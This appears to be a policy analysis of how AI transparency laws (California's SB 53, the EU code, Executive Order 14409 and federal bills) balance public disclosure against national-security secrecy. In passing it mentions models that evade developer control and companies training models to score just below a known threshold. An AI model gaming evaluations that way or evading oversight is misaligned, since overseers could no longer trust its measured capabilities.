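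The agency and the company decide what may be withheld when they sign the contract. SB 53 doesn't require either of them to inform California, so its officials may never learn what they aren't receiving. The word "strictly" probably limits the exception to cases where the company can't obey both the contract and the law, so a confidentiality clause that allowed filings required by law wouldn't qualify.

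California could also choose to give up some incident reports. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A company could then follow the federal rules instead, even if they don't require any report to California. A company that broke the federal rules would also violate SB 53, but OES might have trouble finding out.

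State officials have less freedom to publish information than to share it with other parts of government. Before the attorney general or OES sends an incident report to the legislature, the federal government or another agency, it must "strongly consider" the risks to national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but it may still send the report. Both offices must leave information that poses such risks out of the annual reports they publish.

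### What a company may keep from Brussels

The European Commission's code gives companies much less discretion. Under Measure 7.7, a company must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the company require them. Trade secrecy does not justify a redaction, and neither does the risk that a Chinese spy could steal the information from Brussels.

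This lets the company's home government influence what the AI Office learns. If the United States, citing national security, banned its companies from describing new architectures to foreign authorities, an American signatory could black out those passages and still comply with the code. The AI Office would see the redactions, but the code contains no procedure for checking whether the company had read American law correctly. If the company relied on a classified order, European officials might not be able to read it.

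The code treats other documents differently. Measure 1.4 requires "(unredacted)" access to the company's Safety and Security Framework and makes no exception for national security laws. The Framework contains the company's forecast of when it will have a more dangerous model, which a foreign government might value more than most of the Model Report. If the US government classified that forecast, a US company could not obey both its government and the code. For serious incidents, Measure 9.2 allows redactions that other EU laws require but doesn't mention the laws of non-EU countries.

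Companies can sometimes send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith. But they must immediately send an interim version containing their case that the risks are acceptable and any information required by Measure 7.5, such as new scaling laws and architectures. So they get no extra time for some of the information a rival laboratory would most want.

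Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act separately exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrow. Under recital 24, a system with both military and civilian purposes remains subject to the Act, so an American company can't escape it by selling its chatbot to an army as well as to the public.

The exemption also refers to AI systems, while the Model Report concerns general-purpose models, which companies build into systems. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption would cover a general-purpose model built only for an intelligence agency. Verfassungsblog describes the exemption as the latest stage in a long struggle between EU governments, which want to keep control of national security, and the EU's Court of Justice, which has set conditions on such claims. IViR's *The AI Act National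 Security Exception*, a summary of the same analysis, argues that the exemption conflicts with the court's earlier rulings and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. A future ruling could narrow the exemption further.

### A delay that the Justice Department must approve

Under US securities law, a federal official makes a similar decision. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about a serious cyber incident in a public SEC filing within four business days. They can delay only if the US attorney general decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and the law limits how long the delay can last.

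According to Paul, Weiss, the attorney general can let a company delay disclosure for 30 days and then another 30. A further 60 days is available only if the threat is to national security, and any delay beyond 120 days needs an order from the SEC. Asking for a delay doesn't extend the four-day deadline, so a company that has no answer by then has to disclose.

The test in the Department of Justice's guidance (2023) is whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself was. The department considers dangerous disclosures less common than dangerous incidents and notes that prompt publication often helps national security. An AI company could apply the same test to its redactions. A model's ability to attack power grids is dangerous, but disclosing it may not be, especially if foreign laboratories already know such models are possible.

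The delay took effect in December 2023. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, relays a Wall Street Journal report that it had been used "several times" by June 2024. In one public example, AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. On 12 July, 12 weeks later, it disclosed an incident affecting "nearly all" of its customers (Friedman, 2024, *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident*). The Justice Department had approved a delay on national security grounds.

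A similar rule for AI would work well for security flaws, since a company could publish the details after fixing them. It would work less well for a training method that might still help a rival after 120 days. California couldn't order the US attorney general to review its companies' redactions, so Congress would have to create the procedure.

### Reading rooms for chemical-plant data

A 1999 law restricted information about every American chemical plant that sends risk management plans to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), without requiring anyone to decide which plants were sensitive. The plans include estimates of how an accidental release could affect people outside the site, and officials feared that terrorists would use an online database of these estimates to choose targets. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999)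 provided for rules on public access.

The government had to assess both the benefits and the danger of openness. It found that public access would encourage plants to reduce the risk of accidents, while an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases. EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) describes the resulting compromise. Anyone with government-issued photo identification can visit a federal reading room and read paper copies of the plans for up to 10 plants a month, plus those for plants near their home or workplace. Visitors may take notes by hand but can't photocopy anything. EPA put the less sensitive parts of the plans online, along with a tool that shows whether an address might be in danger from a chemical release but doesn't name the plant.

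Few people use the reading rooms. EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* shows that visits fell from 227 in one reporting period to 76 in the next (2016 to 2018), and then to about 10 a year. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* counts 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year, although the government set up 55 rooms. The state and local agencies that EPA contacted had recorded no visits.

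These figures don't measure public interest in chemical risks. EPA thinks a separate "Right to Know" website has made many visits unnecessary, and the pandemic disrupted the reading rooms in 2020. The online address tool received 349 inquiries in 2019 and 295 in 2020, far more than the reading rooms did. Still, the low numbers suggest that a right to read something isn't worth much to most people if they have to make an appointment and copy it out by hand.

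California could offer a reading room for the internal-use summaries that OES receives. This would give researchers more access than they have now and make it harder for someone in Beijing to collect every document, though an agent with valid identification could still read them in person.

The argument over chemical data has continued. EPA removed a public data tool in April 2025, and in 2026 it proposed to remove the map from its public database and allow searches only by county or facility name, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors changes to government environmental data, objects that EPA hasn't substantiated its security concerns. In *EPA's Proposed Rule Change Will Put National Security at Risk*, Bean and Kolodny (2026) argue that EPA would still reveal too much, because a hostile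 intelligence service could get information from the database that it would otherwise have to use its own resources to gather.

The American and European rules give the decision to different people:

| Rule | Who decides | Test | What they can withhold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 redactions | The developer | "Necessary" to protect national security or another listed interest | Parts of published documents | No routine review; the attorney general could sue |
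| SB 53 contract exception | A federal body and the developer | Strict conflict with their contract | Potentially anything SB 53 requires | No procedure for telling California |
| EU Model Report | The developer, applying its national security laws | The law requires the redaction | Parts of the report | The AI Office sees the gap but may not see the reason |
| SEC delay | The US attorney general | Disclosure poses a substantial risk | The incident disclosure, temporarily | The SEC must approve a delay beyond 120 days |
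| Chemical-plant law | Congress, EPA and the Justice Department | Danger of online access weighed against its benefits | Online access to the most sensitive data from every plant | The public can read paper copies |

### The case for wider secrecy

Some security specialists think the government should decide much more of what AI companies keep secret. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that AI laboratories are strategic national assets, closer to nuclear facilities than to ordinary technology companies. He thinks transparency requirements can't protect them from Chinese espionage. He cites a report by the security firm Gladstone AI, which describes attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000 and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware uses.

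Arnold proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would remain unregulated, with minimal public disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose information and run safety evaluations, but the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, the government would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need security clearances, and the government would audit the data centers.

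His evidence supports improving security more clearly than it supports reducing disclosure. The attacks he describes involve hardware, spies and stolen files, and none depends on a published safety framework. A company could defend itself against all of them and still tell the public how it tests its models.

Classification would also limit who could oversee the most dangerous models. OES staff and outside evaluators might need clearances, and an academic without one couldn't examine the evidence. Arnold, who has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, would keep transparency mandatory for the middle tier. But deciding which models belong in the top tier would be difficult, because he would base the boundary on abilities such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, which companies already try to build into commercial products. If the boundary were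 too low, the government would be classifying models that anyone could buy.

Under Arnold's proposal, a White House task force of laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would set the boundaries. The executives would have mixed motives because Arnold also wants the government to invest in the laboratories' security, so companies with models in the top tier could gain both federal support and protection from outside criticism. The task force would need enough independent members to counter those motives.

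### The case for narrower redactions

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) worries that companies will withhold too much. He was writing about bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. His main objection is to trade secrecy. Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability could qualify.

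A company could therefore hide safety information without breaking the law. Hattingh imagined a new testing procedure that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The company might redact the whole procedure, and readers couldn't then judge whether the tests were any good. Companies could also claim trade secrecy for information that doesn't qualify, since nobody would check the claim. He noted that the other three states' bills let the attorney general request the unredacted text, while California's did not. SB 53 became law without such a provision.

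He proposes that companies should not be able to withhold information as a trade secret when the public needs it to understand catastrophic risks or how a company manages them. Companies would send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them. A company could then defend a redaction or suggest another way to inform the public. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow challenges to trade secret claims, and members of the public can petition for one.

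Hattingh thinks states should act early because the US Constitution treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could not publish pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, because doing so would unconstitutionally take Monsanto's property. EPA could publish data Monsanto submitted after the law changed and the promise no longer applied. If states protect every AI trade secret now, companies could later argue that they invested expecting secrecy.

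Hattingh's proposal would still allow redactions for national security and public safety. This addresses a possible objection that the most valuable trade secrets are often the ones a foreign rival most wants. But it also creates a loophole, because a company that couldn't call its testing method a trade secret might say that publishing it would help China. To judge such claims, the attorney general would need advisers who understood both AI and foreign intelligence. Hattingh suggests that an independent administrative body could review the claims instead.

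The review would create a security risk. A file containing only the passages companies had removed would be an excellent target for spies, because the companies would already have separated the sensitive material from the routine. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the originals at the companies' offices. Companies might also avoid review by writing vaguer frameworks with nothing to redact, and Hattingh acknowledges that they would still have considerable freedom over what to include.

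### What a black bar reveals

A rival can learn something from a redaction even without recovering the missing text. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an American company has a large hidden lead. The company then publishes a framework with a redacted passage on internal use. The analyst believes half of companies with such a lead would redact the passage, compared with only a tenth of companies without one.

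Out of 100 such companies, 20 have the lead and 10 of those redact the passage. Of the 80 without the lead, 8 also redact it. Since 10 of the 18 redacted frameworks come from companies with the lead, a redaction raises the analyst's estimate that a company has the lead from 20 to 56 percent. The estimate rises because companies with the lead are five times as likely to redact the passage. Publishing the framework without a redaction would lower the estimate to about 12 percent.

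The company may still be right to redact. If the passage describes a training method, the rival learns that the company probably has something to protect, but not how to copy it. If the company was trying to hide its lead, however, the redaction reveals much of the secret. Editors had the same problem when the absence of articles alerted Georgy Flyorov to a possible bomb project.

The inference is much weaker if companies redact routinely. If 40 percent of companies without a lead also blacked out the passage, the redaction would raise the analyst's estimate only to about 24 percent. A reader would probably learn more from a passage withheld for national security than from one withheld as a trade secret, since most companies have trade secrets. SB 53 lets a company describe a redaction vaguely when a precise description would defeat its purpose.

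Domestic readers can make the same inference. A legislator in Sacramento who sees a redacted passage on internal use can ask the company about it in a hearing. If the company had removed the topic without marking the omission, both Beijing and the legislator would have learned less.

Anthropic's redactions in its 2026 work with METR show what careful outside review can achieve, but not how companies use SB 53's redaction clause when no outsider sees the original. Anthropic's stated reasons for hiding what drove its research speedup also didn't depend on a national security claim. The law doesn't require OES or anyone else to count redactions or record the reasons companies give for them. A state could ask companies to report how many redactions they made for each reason, without submitting the hidden text.

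### The same gaps for everyone

A uniform rule would stop redactions from revealing which companies have a hidden lead. California could, for example, tell every large developer to leave the same details about unreleased models out of its framework. Companies with and without a hidden lead would then omit the same details, and the analyst's estimate would stay at 20 percent. The chemical-plant law has a similar advantage, because EPA restricts the same data for every plant.

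The protection weakens if companies can choose to publish anyway. EPA notes that some plants chose to publish their restricted data. If AI companies could do the same, those without a hidden lead might publish to reassure customers and regulators, and a company that stayed silent would look suspicious. To prevent this, the state would have to ban publication, not just permit secrecy. A ban would also block harmless disclosures and would probably face a free-speech challenge in court.

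Moving a whole topic into confidential filings is less drastic. SB 53 already does this with internal-use summaries, so a foreign reader can't infer anything from one company's missing summary. The federal government would achieve the same effect if it classified every company's assessments of a particular danger. The more information a uniform rule covers, the less a rival learns from any one company's silence, but the public also loses information about companies that had no good reason to withhold it.

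## The US federal move to classified model assessments in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to test AI models' hacking abilities in secret. Two months later the government decided to keep the program's rules secret as well. Under SB 53, by contrast, companies decide what to redact from their own documents.

### What the order does

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

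The agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, reads the order as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) suggests that even some of the people who built a model might not learn its assessment results, because they lack security clearances.

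The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Under it, developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered, help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive the model. Government access can therefore begin more than 30 days before public release, though news reports often describe the period as the 30 days before release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and sell it in November, government access could begin on 1 September. The order rules out any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

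The order covers less than SB 53 does. Its tests concern only cyber capabilities, whereas California also asks about weapons and about models that evade their developers' control. The 30 days also depend on a planned release, so Heron, the hypothetical model that its maker never sells, would have no review date, although the maker could still ask whether it was covered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to share models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. OES could therefore learn more about internal use from California's confidential summaries than the NSA learns from these reviews.

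### The pause at CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was examining models before the order. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already allowed testing in classified environments.

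Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a 9 June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would still test models and work with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

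The pause threatened to cut off information about rivals, as well as information they could use. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published several of CAISI's assessments of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security. NIST later judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

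A government test of a Chinese model is more useful to American companies deciding whether to install it than to Chinese developers, who can measure their own models without CAISI's help. Published reports of such tests also help show whether the AI race is close, which largely determines whether a better-informed rival makes the race more dangerous. The evidence isn't settled. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The American estimate differs, which outsiders can see only because both governments published their estimates.

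CAISI was publishing again by 23 July, about six weeks after the Journal's report. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented joint work with the British institute on Moonshot's newest model. Either the pause had never covered assessments of Chinese models, or officials had relaxed it. It is unclear whether the pause still applies to those of American models.

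The July assessment reveals something about American models too. It used a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports these results:

| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on the 41 flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
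| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. A Chinese laboratory can't do that as an ordinary customer, so it probably couldn't have measured these averages itself. But Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment did not name the American models. A reader in Beijing learned roughly how far ahead the United States was in hacking skills, but not which company led or how its model carried out the attacks.

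### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many observers expected the framework to be published because the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. The official said the government wasn't going to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

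The White House explained the framework to companies at a meeting the next day. It planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed at the meeting told Axios that the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but didn't clearly define the last two conditions. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

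Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes unhappiness among smaller laboratories, which didn't know the thresholds or who would get early access. The secrecy could also limit what the government learns about companies' models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies that hadn't seen the framework might not volunteer for review.

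The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages that month. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of interest was blacked out, although the first page showed that two White House technology officials took part in the discussion. Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September, but the national cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

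### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to comment to Axios on keeping the framework private, so the fullest arguments for secrecy come from the order itself and from people who criticize parts of it. Hickok, a critic, gives the main argument for a classified benchmark. An adversary who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. A company could also train a model to score just below a threshold it knew. If the tests became public, models might learn the answers in training, which would make high scores meaningless.

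Detailed results are also worth keeping secret because they could help a thief. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what someone could do with stolen weights. A report that listed the kinds of attack a model did best would help a foreign intelligence service decide which company's model to steal. The summaries published under SB 53 don't have to be that specific.

The government's best argument for classification may be that the reviews are voluntary. Companies are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep it secret, and the order calls for protections covering confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participants could face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. A rival would want the answers as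 much as it would want the files in Brussels. But the paper also warns that collecting such details in federal systems could attract hackers, and classification might not keep them out.

These arguments justify keeping the tests and detailed results secret, but they are a much weaker case for withholding the whole framework. A description of where the government keeps models during a review could help a thief, but officials could redact it and publish the definitions, the deadlines and the rules for choosing partners.

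### Objections from people who accept the threat

Budd objected to the CAISI pause in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to its involvement. He also warned that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it. But he wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the other agencies and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

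Budd thinks publication helps the United States compete because other researchers can build on open findings. He pointed out that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. He also cited its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. This is a strong argument for publishing assessments of Chinese models, but it applies less clearly to a detailed account of how an unreleased American model breaks into computers. The phrase "to the extent possible" would let officials withhold such an account.

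De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. Her complaint is that companies and the public can't tell what rules the reviewers follow. She would judge the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
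- Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
- How can a developer challenge a decision?
- What will the public learn, and when?

She argues that classification should protect specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Her precedent is export control, where for decades the US government published the encryption strengths and computing speeds that triggered its rules but classified its methods of assessment. For AI, she wants yearly unclassified figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and prompt public notice, with reasons, whenever a review ends in a restriction.

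If the government announced that it had restricted a model after a cyber review, analysts in Beijing could conclude that the model had done very well on the NSA's tests. They would probably find out about the restriction anyway if the model were already in use. De Mooy notes that a government order took Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days in the summer of 2026, which every customer could see. An announcement about a model that nobody outside the company had heard of would reveal much more. In that case, a yearly total of restrictions would be safer than a prompt notice, though a reader might still guess which company was involved, as with California's anonymized incident reports.

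Hickok adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market group, also objected, arguing that a secret testing regime violates the rule of law.

### Publication in California, classification in Washington

The order does not override state AI laws. California's SB 53 still requires public documents, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January. A company could therefore have to publish its own account of a model's dangers while the government's account of the same model stays classified.

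Suppose a company gives a covered model to trusted partners, who use it to find flaws in their own software. As with Mythos, a large developer would probably have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it shared the model. If it knew the model's classified score, it could omit the score on national security grounds. Readers in Sacramento and Beijing would see the company's conclusions but could not compare them with the NSA's. The company would still have an incentive to play down the risk, and the public could not see the most independent check on that incentive.

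SB 53 has an exception for federal contracts. If the secret framework's nondisclosure terms were part of such a contract, a company might claim that they excused it from a state filing. California officials couldn't judge that claim without seeing the terms.

### Federal bills and the September accord

Congress could replace the state disclosure rules with national ones. Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and, before each release, the results of their risk assessments. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).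 The draft would also establish CAISI in law, with $300 million over three years. A few days after the draft's release, the White House reportedly paused CAISI's public reports.

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. This is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Earlier attempts had failed, including one that the Senate rejected 99 to 1, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats opposed the new draft within hours. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains.

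The sponsors later split their draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists its main requirements, including model cards (public descriptions of individual models), audits and incident reports. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

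Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require companies to disclose information about recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building its successors, and to undergo audits of it. No state law requires companies to publish much about this, and the information would be very useful to a rival. How much foreign rivals could learn from the disclosures would depend largely on whether companies made them to the public or to a regulator.

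De Mooy mentions another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. The public might not hear of these incidents, and foreign readers would learn nothing from a notice unless someone leaked or published it. Business leaders were still calling for mandatory incident reporting in November, which suggests the bill had not passed.

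The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September doesn't displace state law. It calls for auditors or evaluators, and their agreements with the companies will mainly determine what the public learns from them.

| Federal measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | Who gets the information | Effect on state disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; framework withheld from the public | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None directly |
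| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Independent auditors or evaluators | None |
| Great American AI Act | Divided into separate bills | The public and auditors | Would suspend state rules on building models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Before a House committee; Trahan rewriting it | The public, auditors and the government | Would replace them; the new version would spare stricter ones |
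| AI Incident Reporting Act | Apparently not passed | The Commerce Department and Congress | Unclear |

The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

### China as an argument against state laws

Officials often mention China when they oppose state AI laws, but they usually argue that the laws will slow American companies down. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump presented his December 2025 order against those laws as a way to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national framework and keep pace with China. When Kimi K3 came out, White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. Neither argument depends on what Chinese readers learn from an American company's safety framework.

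The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a report on Chinese AI on 20 November, with a classified annex. In one of its five main findings, the committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and adds that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. The committee does not blame state disclosure laws in any of the five findings, though the report would be a natural place to make that argument.

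The reported reason for the CAISI pause, that published information could be dangerous, comes closer. But it concerned the government's tests of what models can do, and officials feared misuse by anyone, not only foreign governments. In Congress, the main supporters of preemption don't seem to think safety frameworks help China. Obernolte's draft would take authority away from California but still make companies publish their frameworks, which people in China could read.
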